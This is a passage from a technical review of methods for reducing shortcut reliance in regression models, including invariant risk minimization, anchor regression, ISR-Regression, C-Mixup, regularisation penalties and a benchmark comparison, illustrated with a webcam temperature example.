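$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for all } e$$

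Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. With squared error, the condition means that examples with the same features have the same average target in every environment. The noise may differ between environments, which ICP does not allow. In an example from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, a cause $X_1$ affects $Y$ with noise of variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The slope on $X_1$ is 1 in both, so IRM can accept $X_1$, but ICP rejects it because the residuals have different variances.

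Arjovsky and colleagues also show why training for the worst environment is not enough. Under mild conditions, the model this produces is a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' losses. In the webcam example, training on any weighted average of the two years is like training on data with a single correlation between 0.7 and 0.9, so the weight on the tint stays between 0.46 and 0.76.

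The constrained problem is very hard to solve, so they proposed a penalised version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\Big\|\nabla_{w}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\Big\|^2$$

$\Phi$ now produces the prediction itself. The penalty measures whether multiplying all predictions by a constant slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in an environment. A linear model of the webcam data has zero penalty in both years only if its weight on the tint is zero, so an unlimited penalty gives the scenery-only model. But the weight on the tint falls very slowly as $\lambda$ increases.

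| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Weight on scenery | Weight on tint | MSE on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Adding a small weight on the tint to the scenery-only model lowers the training loss in proportion to that weight but raises the penalty only in proportion to its sixth power. Even a strong penalty can therefore leave some weight on this shortcut.

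#### Published failures and replies

The original paper's main guarantee covers linear representations and linear predictors. As *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) summarises it, a predictor that is invariant across diverse enough training environments is also invariant across all others.

Later papers found that this requires many environments. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) reports the main result of *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), for binary classification with normally distributed features. IRM with linear predictors needs more training environments than there are spurious dimensions, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and it fails to find the invariant predictor when predictors are nonlinear. Wang and colleagues also cite *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) among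 the papers in which IRM or its variants fail on simple data.

Ahuja and colleagues, whose comparison of regression and classification came up earlier, responded by adding a penalty on the variance of the features. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* takes a causal approach to the nonlinear case. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) replaces the IRMv1 condition. Its version for several environments requires the mean squared error to be the same for high and low predictions within each environment, though it may differ between environments. On the two years of webcam data, which are normally distributed with mean zero, the new condition selects the same linear models as IRMv1's. Wang and colleagues avoid the difficult optimisation with a method described below.

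### Anchor regression

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that protects against shifts up to a chosen size, without trying to remove every unstable feature. This protection reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary data.

The anchor $A$ is a variable that influences the data but is not influenced by them, such as the site or the year. If $P_A$ denotes the part of a quantity that the anchor can predict linearly, anchor regression minimises

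$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y - X^\top b)\big)^2\big]$$

When the anchor is a set of environments, $P_A$ replaces each residual with the average residual in its environment. The first term measures the spread of the errors within environments, and the second measures how far the predictions are too high or too low on average in each environment. With $\gamma = 1$ the sum is the ordinary squared error. A larger $\gamma$ penalises differences between environments more heavily.

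Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this objective equals the largest mean squared error over a set of shifted distributions. The shifts have the same directions as those the anchor caused in training, but can be up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as large. The proof assumes a linear causal model in which shifts add a constant or random amount to some variables and leave the noise unchanged. The anchor may affect the target directly, and hidden variables may affect both the inputs and the target.

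To illustrate the trade-off, suppose now that the correlation between tint and temperature is 0.9 in both years, but the average tint is one standard deviation below normal in the first year and one above in the second. The table gives the mean squared error for different average tints at deployment, measured in standard deviations from normal.

| $\gamma$ | Weight on tint | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2.24 | Shift of 5 |
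|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 3.02 | 14.5 |
| 1 (least squares) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each setting is best for the worst shift in its own range. For $\gamma = 5$ the range ends at $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24.

The true causal effect does not always give the best predictions. In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, a hidden variable affects both the input and the target. The causal coefficient is 1, and the least-squares coefficient is about 1.67. When the input shifts by 1.8, their equations give a mean squared error of 5.0 for the causal coefficient, 4.7 for least squares and 4.3 for anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$. The causal coefficient has the lowest error of the three only for larger shifts.

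Anchor regression's guarantee covers larger versions of the shifts already seen in training (*Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, 2018). If brightness never shifted in training, the method gives no protection when it shifts at deployment. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) studies such cases, where the training data only partly determine the worst-case error.

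Anchor regression is also weak against rare shifts, because its guarantee depends on the average squared size of the training shifts. If 1% of the training pictures have a tint shifted by 5 standard deviations, the mean squared shift is only 0.25, and with $\gamma = 5$ the guarantee extends to shifts of about 1.1 standard deviations. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) proposes a modified version to address this. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) applies anchor regression to hospital data, with the aim of predicting well for patients from a new database.

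### ISR-Regression

Wang and colleagues' method, ISR-Regression, looks for the directions in which the features move between environments and removes them. It has four steps:

1. Average the features over all the examples in each environment.
2. Run principal component analysis on these averages, to find the directions along which they differ most.
3. Discard as many of these directions as there are spurious dimensions, and keep the directions perpendicular to them.
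4. Fit an ordinary linear regression to all the data, using only what remains.

The method can work even when each feature mixes core and spurious information. Suppose the two measured features are $x + s$ and $x - s$, where $x$ is the scenery and $s$ is the tint, and the cameras are one unit redder in the second year while the temperatures stay the same. The features average (0, 0) in the first year and (1, −1) in the second. The method discards the direction (1, −1) and keeps the sum of the two features, which is $2x$ and does not depend on the tint.

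#### The theorem and its causal model

The theorem assumes that the core features $z_c$ have the same normal distribution in every environment and determine the target. The spurious features $z_e$ depend on the core features in a way that changes with the environment $e$:

$$y = w_c^\top z_c + b_c, \qquad z_e = W^e z_c + b_e$$

The model's input is a linear mixture of the core features $z_c$ and the spurious features $z_e$, and both could in principle be recovered from it. ISR-Regression finds exactly the core features and the best linear predictor based on them if each environment has unlimited data, there are more environments than spurious dimensions, and the average spurious features differ enough between environments to span all those dimensions.

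Under these assumptions, however, ordinary least squares would find the same predictor. The core features determine the target without noise, so a model that uses only them has zero error, and the condition on the averages ensures that no other linear model has zero error in every environment. This is the earlier case in which the attribute adds no information. The theorem therefore shows that the method is correct, but not that it outperforms ERM when data is ample.

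#### Experiments

Wang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data from this causal model, with 5 core dimensions, 3 to 6 spurious ones and 10,000 examples per environment. They made the spurious features 50 times larger in scale so that regularised training would favour them. When there were more environments than spurious dimensions, ISR-Regression roughly matched an oracle, a model trained on data without the shortcut. With fewer environments, it still had a lower error than ERM and IRMv1. IRMv1 had a higher error than ERM.

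They then applied it to the internal features of trained neural networks. They replaced only the last layer and kept the rest of the network fixed. One dataset was RCF-MNIST, in which the target is the rotation angle of a clothing picture and the training pictures become redder as the angle increases. The other was Law School, in which the target is a student's undergraduate grade average. They resampled its training data so that high grades were more common for one gender.

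| Dataset and measure | Original training | Before | After ISR-Regression | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCF-MNIST, average RMSE | ERM | 0.262 | 0.247 | 0.112 |
| | IRM | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.112 |
| RCF-MNIST, worst-group RMSE | ERM | 0.291 | 0.270 | 0.164 |
| | IRM | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.164 |
| Law School, average $R^2$ | ERM | 0.224 | 0.239 | 0.321 |
| | Reweighting | 0.231 | 0.249 | 0.321 |
| | GroupDRO | 0.209 | 0.227 | 0.321 |
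| Law School, worst-group $R^2$ | ERM | 0.163 | 0.193 | 0.299 |
| | Reweighting | 0.173 | 0.212 | 0.299 |
| | GroupDRO | 0.172 | 0.193 | 0.299 |

RMSE is the root mean squared error, so lower is better. $R^2$ is the share of the target's variance that the model explains, so higher is better.

The improvements are fairly consistent but small. On RCF-MNIST, ISR-Regression closed 10% of the gap between ERM and the oracle in average error, and 17% of the gap in worst-group error. The size of the errors suggests that the angles were scaled to run from 0 to 1. If so, always predicting 0.5 would give an RMSE of about 0.289, so even the corrected network was only moderately better than a constant. On Law School, the gain for reweighting is smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.039 for the average $R^2$ after correction).

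The colour in RCF-MNIST varies continuously, but ISR-Regression and IRM both need separate environments. Wang and colleagues created them by sorting the pictures into bins, apparently ten, by average red value. The average features of ten bins can differ along at most nine directions in the network's 512-dimensional feature space. The bins also break the theorem's assumption that the average core features are the same in every environment, because redder training pictures have larger angles.

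### How the environments have to differ

Each method responds to a particular kind of difference between environments. The table shows the results of all four on the webcam example, with unlimited data, two equally large environments and the strongest possible penalty for IRMv1 and anchor regression. Each pair of numbers gives the weights on scenery and tint, which are 0.50 and 0 for the scenery-only model.

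| Difference between the two environments | Subsets ICP accepts | IRMv1 | Anchor regression | ISR-Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.9 or 0.7 | Empty; scenery | 0.50, 0 | 0.26, 0.59 | 0.26, 0.59 |
| Average tint of −1 or +1 | Empty; scenery | 0.37, 0.28 | 0.50, 0 | 0.50, 0 |
| Average temperature of −1 or +1 | None | 0.17, 0.82 | 0.19, 0.90 | 0, 0 |
| Tint below or above average | Tint; both | 0.16, 0.76 | 0.16, 0.76 | 0.16, −0.14 |

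In the first row, every average is zero in both environments. Anchor regression and ISR-Regression use only averages, so they cannot detect that the link has changed, and both return the pooled least-squares model.

IRMv1 fails to exclude the shortcut in the second row, although the original IRM condition would. The pooled model predicts too high in one environment and too low in the other, but multiplying its predictions by a constant would not reduce its error in either, so the penalty is zero.

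#### When the target moves too

The third row is the most important for the webcam task. If each camera is an environment, the average temperature differs between environments, and the averages of both features change with it. ISR-Regression then discards the direction along which temperature changes the features, leaving $0.9\,x - s$, in which the temperature cancels. Temperature would also cancel with more features, as long as they depend linearly on it and the environments differ only in their average temperature.

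Anchor regression raises the weight on the tint to 0.90. This is reasonable given its goal. Judging by the training environments, future shifts will be changes in temperature, and the tint follows temperature just as the scenery does. But if the link between tint and temperature breaks, its mean squared error on balanced data is 1.50, compared with 1.30 for a model trained in the ordinary way on data with a correlation of 0.9.

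ICP rejects every subset, which at least shows that its assumptions do not hold. The underlying problem is that temperature causes the scenery. The same patch of half-melted snow suggests a higher temperature at a warm site than at a cold one, so even the relation between scenery and temperature changes with the climate. Comparing the average target across environments is a simple check before using ISR-Regression. Its causal model implies equal averages, so a clear difference means the theorem does not apply.

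### Too few environments

With a single environment, ICP returns no causes, and the ordinary ERM solution already satisfies the IRM condition. Two environments may not be enough either. Suppose images from the new cameras are redder and brighter by one unit each, and both properties are spurious. ISR-Regression finds only one direction of change, the sum of redness and brightness, and removes it. The model can still use the difference between the two as a shortcut.

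In general, $E$ environments reveal at most $E - 1$ directions. Wang and colleagues recommend removing those directions even when there are too few environments to find all the spurious dimensions. The number of spurious dimensions in a neural network is unknown, so they used performance on a validation set to choose how many to assume and how strongly to shrink each direction. If the validation set contains the shortcut, this method will tend to remove too little, just as it tends to make an independence penalty too weak.

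Peters and colleagues describe a trade-off: dividing the data into more environments can help ICP identify more causes, but it leaves fewer examples in each environment, which reduces statistical power. Merging two environments keeps ICP's guarantee against false discoveries, but ICP may then identify fewer causes.

### Where environments come from

The most reliable environments are usually those recorded during data collection, such as sites, years, instruments or experimental batches. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling data before splitting them into training and test sets, a common practice, destroys this information. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise choosing the anchor variable to match the kind of change the model should withstand, so a model that has to work at new locations needs location as its anchor.

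When no environments are recorded, researchers have to construct them. Peters and colleagues allow splitting the data by any variable that the target does not affect, directly or indirectly. When predicting temperature from pictures, researchers could split by calendar year or camera model, but not by temperature itself or by the amount of snow in the picture, which depends on temperature.

The last row of the earlier table shows how a split that breaks this rule can mislead. In the two-feature example the target generates the tint, so splitting the pictures by tint is not allowed. Within both halves, the best prediction from scenery and tint is still $0.16\,x + 0.76\,s$, because selecting pictures by tint does not change the expected temperature for a given scenery and tint. The shortcut therefore looks stable, while the scenery alone looks unstable because the same scenery goes with higher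 temperatures in the redder half. ICP would identify the tint as a cause of temperature, and IRMv1 and anchor regression would keep the ordinary ERM model. ISR-Regression would produce the same poor model as regressing the tint out of the scenery.

The red-value bins in RCF-MNIST are a split of this kind, because the researchers made the colour depend on the angle. The Law School data have a related problem if the two genders served as environments, because the resampling gave them different average grades. In both cases, the small improvements came from settings that did not meet the theorem's conditions. For the webcams, a better choice would be two periods with similar weather at the same sites, one before and one after the operator replaced the cameras. The temperatures would then have nearly the same distribution in both periods, while the tint would change.

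## Can mixing examples or regularisation help when the attribute is not recorded?

Reweighting and independence penalties require the attribute of each training example, and methods that compare environments require at least an environment label. Many datasets have neither. A practitioner can still use methods that need only the inputs and targets, such as blending examples, penalising large model weights or giving more weight to examples the model gets wrong.

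### Mixup with a continuous target

Mixup creates new training examples by blending pairs of existing ones. It draws two examples at random, picks a proportion $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and blends the inputs and the targets in that proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Mixup draws the mixing proportion from a Beta distribution, whose shape determines how often the blends are close to half and half. A variant called Manifold Mixup blends the network's internal features instead of the raw inputs.

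In classification, a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label with the same proportions, which describes the picture fairly. In regression, the blended target is a single number and may be wrong. *C-Mixup* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with pictures of objects whose orientation a network has to estimate. Suppose one picture shows a chair turned by 10° and another by 350°. Both chairs face almost forwards, but an equal blend gets a target of 180°, which means facing backwards.

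The blended target is correct if the target is a linear function of whatever training blends. In the two-feature webcam example, where this holds, mixup neither does harm nor removes the shortcut, because blending random pairs shrinks all the variances and covariances by the same factor and so leaves the best weights unchanged. When the relation is curved, mixup can make predictions worse. On a small dataset of noise levels from aircraft wing sections, Yao and colleagues measured a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 3.73 with mixup and 2.90 with ERM.

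### C-Mixup

C-Mixup avoids most of the wrong targets by preferring partners with similar targets. For example $i$, it draws partner $j$ with probability

$$P(j \mid i) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(y_i - y_j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With a bandwidth $\sigma$ of 2 °C, a picture taken at 10 °C is 0.61 times as likely to be paired with a given picture at 12 °C as with one at 10 °C. It is almost never paired with a picture at 20 °C. A very large bandwidth gives plain mixup, and a very small one gives results close to ERM.

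The method compares targets because distances between raw images are slow to compute and often misleading. They can also preserve the shortcut, because if the objects come in red and blue, the most similar images tend to have the same colour, and so do their blends. Choosing partners with similar targets pairs red objects with blue ones in the same orientation. Yao and colleagues argue that such blends average out the colour and encourage the network to rely on features that are stable across domains, without needing domain labels.

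#### The robustness theorem

Their theorem on robustness describes a case where this averaging works perfectly. The target is a linear function of the invariant features $z$ plus a little noise, and the other features $a$ have no effect on it. The training data come from two domains in matched pairs. The two examples in a pair have almost the same invariant features and opposite values of the others:

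$$x_i = (z_i,\; a_i), \qquad x_i' \approx (z_i,\; -a_i)$$

Blending the two examples in a pair equally keeps $z_i$ and cancels $a_i$. The theorem holds when there is very little noise and the bandwidth is small enough that C-Mixup nearly always blends an example with its partner. The model is a ridge regression whose penalty must lie in a certain range and represents the implicit regularisation of neural networks. Under these conditions, C-Mixup has lower mean squared error than plain mixup and mixup based on input similarity. The theorem does not include a comparison with ERM.

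The theorem also assumes covariate shift and, more importantly, that the features $a$ are unrelated to the target in training. This means that for every example with a reddish tint, there is one with the opposite tint and almost the same temperature. Using such a feature would do little to reduce training error, whereas a shortcut forms because the feature does predict the target.

#### When the attribute follows the target

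In the two-feature example, the attribute is linked to the target. The tint is $0.9\,y$ plus noise, and the scenery is $y$ plus noise. Blending two pictures with the same temperature in equal parts halves the variance of both noise terms and leaves $0.9\,y$ and $y$ unchanged, so both the tint and the scenery predict the temperature more precisely.

| Training data | Weight on scenery | Weight on tint | MSE on balanced data |
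|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.16 | 0.76 | 1.30 |
| Blends of random pairs | 0.16 | 0.76 | 1.30 |
| Equal blends of pairs with the same temperature | 0.17 | 0.82 | 1.39 |

Mixing examples with similar targets therefore averages out only the part of the attribute that is unrelated to the target. It leaves the part that varies with the target, which causes the shortcut.

### Two tests on coloured, rotated clothing

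Yao and colleagues created RCF-MNIST, the set of rotated clothing pictures mentioned earlier, to test C-Mixup against a deliberate shortcut. The target is the rotation, scaled to a number $g$ between 0 and 1. In 80% of the training pictures, the clothing has a red intensity of $g$ and a blue intensity of $1-g$, so it gets redder as the angle increases. The other 20% have the two intensities swapped. In the test set the proportions are reversed, so 80% of the pictures have swapped intensities.

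Wang and colleagues later tested C-Mixup on the modified version they also used for ISR-Regression. Colour and angle had the same kind of link in their training data but were uncorrelated in the test set. The table gives the average RMSE from both papers, with standard deviations. The last two rows are calculations that assume all angles are equally common.

| Method | Colours reversed at test (Yao and colleagues) | Colours uncorrelated at test (Wang and colleagues) |
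|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.162 ± 0.003 | 0.262 ± 0.007 |
| Mixup | 0.176 ± 0.003 | 0.250 ± 0.004 |
| C-Mixup | 0.146 ± 0.005 | 0.260 ± 0.014 |
| *Best linear prediction from colour alone* | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| *Always predicting 0.5* | 0.29 | 0.29 |

In the first test, C-Mixup clearly did better than both alternatives. Yao and colleagues also report an error of 0.111 when the test colours followed the training rule, so C-Mixup recovered about a third of the accuracy ERM lost to the shift. Both mixup results come from Manifold Mixup.

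In the second test, C-Mixup had almost the same error as ERM and a higher one than plain mixup. Wang and colleagues suggest that blending pictures with similar angles may let the network learn the link between colour and angle. A calculation supports this. Colour and angle have a correlation of 0.60 in the training set. Blending random pairs does not change it, but blending pictures with the same angle in equal parts raises it to 0.73. In 64% of these same-angle pairs, both pictures follow the colour rule, so the blend does too. In another 32%, one picture follows the rule and the other breaks it, so the colours average to an even purple at any angle. This averaging depends on the 20% of pictures that break the rule, because without them C-Mixup would have no contrasting colours to blend.

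#### Do the results conflict?

The two papers disagree less than their rankings suggest. Wang and colleagues used the settings that Yao and colleagues recommend, but the test sets differ, so the errors measure different things. In the second test, C-Mixup did worse than plain mixup by 0.010, which is less than the standard deviation of C-Mixup's own result. That test is not good evidence that C-Mixup is worse than plain mixup, but it shows no benefit over ERM.

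The error sizes are harder to reconcile. A model that relies on colour should do worse when the colours are reversed than when they are uncorrelated, as the colour-only row shows. Yet all three methods had much larger errors in the second test.

One possible explanation is that colour still helps a model predict rotation on the reversed test set. In both training and test, a picture with a red intensity of 0.3 has a rotation of either 0.3 or 0.7. A network could read the exact number from the colour and use the shape only to decide between those two values. It would make no errors on either set. If the test colours were random, the same network would have an RMSE of about 0.20. Wang and colleagues state that colour and angle are uncorrelated in their test set, which is consistent with random colours but does not prove that the colours were random.

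#### Shifts without a known shortcut

C-Mixup also did well on other datasets where the test data came from new domains. When it was used to predict crime rates in US states absent from the training data, the RMSE in the worst domain was 0.146, compared with 0.173 for ERM. On PovertyMap, where models estimate wealth in African villages from satellite images and are tested on new countries, the worst-domain correlation was 0.53, compared with 0.50 for ERM. The standard deviation across data splits was 0.07 for both methods, so that difference could easily be chance.

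These gains do not show that C-Mixup removed a shortcut. It also reduced the error on all five datasets that Yao and colleagues used to test ordinary generalisation, so part of the improvement may come from less overfitting.

### Ordering the features by target

Rank-N-Contrast also uses the distances between targets, but to train the network's internal features rather than to create new examples. It trains the network to give similar features to examples with similar targets. The features of a picture taken at 10 °C, for example, should be closer to those of a picture taken at 12 °C than to those of one taken at 20 °C. A separate predictor then estimates the target from the features.

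If a network achieved this order perfectly on varied data, two pictures with the same temperature would have the same features whichever camera took them. The features would then have the conditional independence that the CIRCE penalty is meant to produce, even if nobody had recorded which camera took each picture.

When the evidence is noisy, however, a shortcut can improve the ordering in training. In the two-feature example, suppose the network summarises each picture in one number. Using the scenery alone, it orders a random pair of pictures correctly by temperature 75% of the time. Using the ERM combination, which relies mostly on the tint, it does so 87% of the time in training and 56% once the tint becomes uninformative. A method that rewards correct ordering on the training data would therefore favour the combination that relies on the shortcut.

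### Regularisation

Regularisation penalises large weights without requiring anyone to identify the attribute. Bombari and Mondelli's analysis, described earlier, showed that a ridge penalty can make a model rely on a spurious feature it would otherwise ignore. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) compare several penalties in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* and find that they can also suppress the core features.

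They divide the inputs of a linear model into known concepts $C$, which experts know to affect the target, and features that a network has extracted automatically. The extracted features are a mixture of unknown concepts $U$, which also affect the target, and shortcuts $S$, which do not. Training has no labels to tell these two apart. The comparison covers four main penalties:

- The lasso, or L1, penalises the absolute weights on $U$ and $S$ and tends to set many of them to zero.
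- Ridge, or L2, penalises their squares.
- Expert Yielded Estimates (EYE) combines the two ideas and favours the known concepts.
- Causal effect regularisation is a ridge penalty that is stronger for features with a small estimated causal effect on the target.

#### A general claim about ridge

Hong and colleagues state that the lasso and EYE can increase the weight on a shortcut, but that ridge and causal effect regularisation never do. The claim about ridge is incorrect, because a ridge penalty raised the weight on the tint from zero in the earlier noise-free webcam example. They prove that the penalty shrinks certain combinations of the weights, but then assume that each individual weight shrinks too. The penalty also reduced the weight on the scenery in that example, which illustrates their warning about core features.

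#### When a penalty removes the shortcut

A second result gives conditions for removing the shortcut completely when there is one feature of each kind. The target is $\beta_c C + \beta_u U$, and the shortcut is an exact combination of the two concepts:

$$S = \delta_c C + \delta_u U$$

A weight of $t$ on $S$ can replace weights of $\delta_c t$ on $C$ and $\delta_u t$ on $U$ without changing any training prediction. The penalty therefore decides which version the model uses. If all the coefficients are positive and the lasso penalises all three weights, as it does in the proof, it avoids the shortcut when

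$$\delta_c + \delta_u \leq 1$$

When $\delta_c + \delta_u$ is above 1, a single weight on the shortcut adds less to the lasso penalty than the weights it replaces. Suppose both concepts have a true weight of 1. If $\delta_c$ and $\delta_u$ are both 0.4, the lasso gives the shortcut no weight. If both are 0.8, it moves all the weight to the shortcut. A weak ridge penalty gives the shortcut a weight of about 0.61 in the first case and 0.70 in the second. With positive coefficients, ridge never removes the shortcut completely, because spreading the weight over a third feature always lowers the sum of squares.

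Hong and colleagues recommend standardising the data, arguing that this makes $\delta_c + \delta_u$ equal to 1, but that does not follow. If the two concepts are uncorrelated and all three features have a variance of 1, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. The coefficients could then be 0.6 and 0.8, and their sum of 1.4 violates the condition for the lasso.

Causal effect regularisation can remove the shortcut if its penalty on $S$ is large enough. A penalty that large requires accurately estimating that $S$ has almost no causal effect, which amounts to knowing which feature is the shortcut.

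#### Experiments

The synthetic experiments use two known and two unknown concepts, all independent and normally distributed, with the target

$$Y = 4C_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}C_2 + U_1 + 2U_2$$

At test time, the shortcut is random noise. The lasso and ridge penalties do not apply to the known concepts here.

When the shortcut $S$ combined only the known concepts, all the penalties worked, because the model could get the same information from $C_1$ and $C_2$ without a penalty. When $S$ was $-\tfrac{1}{2}C_2 + U_1 + 2U_2$, the lasso moved the weight from the unknown concepts to $S$, because one penalised weight on $S$ could replace two on $U_1$ and $U_2$. Ridge divided the weight among all three. The lasso, ridge and EYE all made the model depend more on the shortcut than training without a penalty did. They also failed when the shortcut was the target plus noise.

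Only causal effect regularisation succeeded in all three cases. But Hong and colleagues had set the shortcut's causal effect to 0.001 and every other variable's to 1, which gave the method information that is missing when the attribute is not recorded.

A further experiment varied the correlation between the shortcut and the unknown concepts. The training error was practically zero throughout, and the table gives the mean squared error on test data.

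| Correlation of $S$ and $U$ in training | No penalty | Lasso | Ridge | EYE | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 4.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

Ridge and EYE became much worse than no penalty, and the training error did not reveal this. The lasso was still accurate at a correlation of 0.33, so it was more robust here than Hong and colleagues' general conclusion suggests.

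They also used real patient data, predicting length of stay in intensive care from 19 variables in the MIMIC-IV database. They added ten artificial shortcuts that closely followed length of stay in training and were random at test time. Removing these with the penalties was difficult, as it was in the synthetic case where the shortcut was the target plus noise. They classified a variable as a known concept if its correlation with length of stay was above 0.1. That rule would be risky in practice because a strong shortcut would also be classified as a known concept and would not be penalised.

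The penalties worked even less well in neural networks. When Hong and colleagues applied them to the first layer of a small network, the penalties failed even for the shortcut based only on known concepts. A network can compensate for small weights in one layer with larger weights in the next.

### Using the model's own errors

Some classification methods infer the missing attribute from the examples a model gets wrong. *Just Train Twice* trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples that the first misclassified. If the first model relies on the background, many of these examples will show birds against an unusual background.

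The obvious version for regression gives extra weight to examples with large errors. It would work on the invented data from the mountain pass and the harbour, where the temperature takes only two values. The ERM model's error is about 1.6 standard deviations on the 100 pictures that contradict the shortcut and less than 0.5 on almost all the others, so the largest errors identify exactly those 100. Weighting each of them 19 times as heavily is the same as inverse weighting, which removes the shortcut in this example.

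The same procedure has no effect when tint and temperature are continuous. In the two-feature example, the ERM model's errors have the same distribution for every combination of scenery and tint. Large positive and negative errors are equally common, so extra weight on both leaves the best prediction unchanged. The pictures with large errors are those where the tint and the scenery together are misleading, so giving them more weight does not make the model rely more on the scenery.

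In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang use a classifier's errors to find likely shortcuts, then retrain only its last layer. They take examples that the classifier assigns to the same class, some correctly and some wrongly, and search its internal features for directions that are enough to produce that prediction. Examples from different classes share these directions, so the directions probably do not define the class. Retraining makes them useless for predicting the class. The examples should come from held-out data, since the model may have memorised its training set.

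This definition depends on having classes. In the webcam example, two pictures with the same predicted temperature typically differ by about 6 °C in true temperature because the evidence is noisy. If the definition were applied directly to regression, almost every pair would count as evidence of a shortcut. Someone would have to decide how large a difference is suspicious, and that threshold would have to exceed the differences that the model's ordinary errors produce. Zheng and colleagues analyse their approach mathematically for linear regression, but the algorithm itself sorts examples by class.

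Methods that infer the attribute during training generally still need it recorded in the validation data, to specify which shortcut to remove.

Retraining the last layer is easier to adapt to a continuous target, and researchers did this in two of the studies described earlier. However, ISR-Regression needs environment labels, and Yang and colleagues used retraining to correct an uneven target distribution, not a shortcut. The retraining data matters more than the choice of layer. If a network's features represent scenery and tint separately, refitting the last layer on balanced data removes the shortcut, but refitting it on ordinary held-out data does not. Collecting balanced data usually requires knowing the attribute.

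## How do the methods compare on the same data?

The studies in the previous sections used different datasets and measures, so we cannot rank their results. Xu and colleagues provide the broadest comparison for shortcuts in regression, with up to twelve methods on four datasets. On each dataset, the best method's average error is 2% to 9% lower than ERM's. Several features of the benchmark make it hard to tell how much of that gain comes from removing a shortcut.

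### The four datasets

| Dataset | Target | Attribute | Training | Validation | Test | Training examples per attribute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | Age, 1 to 116 years | 5 ethnicity groups | 17,620 | 2,753 | 3,730 | 830 to 8,392 |
| SkyFinder | Temperature, −27.2 to 50.0 °C | 47 cameras | 64,945 | 9,335 | 6,766 | 14 to 3,464 |
| PovertyMap | Wealth index, −1.1 to 2.5 | 20 countries | 6,034 | 475 | 545 | 97 to 1,159 |
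| CodeNet | Running time, 0 to 1,000 ms | 13 programming languages | 19,500 | 6,374 | 6,374 | 1,500 |

The PovertyMap inputs are satellite images of towns and villages, and the CodeNet inputs are computer programs. The validation and test sets are more evenly spread over attributes and targets than the training sets. The published counts don't fully agree, because the text lists 1,521 training images for Tanzania, which is more than the maximum in the table.

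For the three image datasets, Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, for 400 passes through the data. For CodeNet, they started from a language model that other researchers had trained to predict numbers from code, and adjusted only its decoder, which produces the output. They report averages over five random seeds and break the errors down by the number of training examples in each cell, from many-shot to zero-shot, except that CodeNet has no zero-shot category.

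### Overall errors

The table gives the mean absolute error on the test sets. Resampling draws rare examples more often during training, and class-balanced loss is a variant of inverse weighting.

| Method | Age (years) | Temperature (°C) | Wealth index | Running time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 7.39 | 3.68 | 0.504 | 268.7 |
| Resampling | 7.64 | 3.62 | 0.506 | – |
| Square-root weights | 7.31 | 3.53 | 0.512 | 248.2 |
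| Inverse weights | 8.42 | 4.25 | 0.522 | 253.7 |
| Class-balanced loss | 8.37 | 4.23 | 0.515 | 251.9 |
| LDS | 7.23 | 3.85 | 0.501 | 263.1 |
| GroupDRO | 7.43 | 3.62 | 0.492 | – |
| DANN | 7.97 | 4.04 | 0.689 | 276.0 |
| Rank-N-Contrast | 7.38 | **3.49** | 0.494 | – |
| L-MDS | 7.30 | 3.54 | **0.486** | **243.4** |
| F-MDS | **7.22** | 3.56 | 0.488 | 250.5 |
| L-MDS and F-MDS together | 7.42 | 3.58 | 0.492 | 249.4 |

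At least one of the two new methods clearly beats ERM on every dataset except perhaps PovertyMap, but their lead over the other methods is small. On faces, the error of LDS is only 0.01 years higher than that of F-MDS. On webcam pictures, Rank-N-Contrast and square-root weights both beat the new methods. Combining L-MDS and F-MDS gives a higher overall error than the better of the two on every dataset, and on faces the combination does slightly worse than ERM.

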